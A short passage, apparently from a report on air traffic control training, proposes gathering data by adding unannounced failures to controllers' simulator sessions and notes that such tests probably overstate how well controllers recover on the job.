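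Centres could collect the results gradually by adding one unannounced failure to each controller's regular simulator training and pooling the data. As with other simulator tests, the results would probably overstate how well controllers would recover at work.
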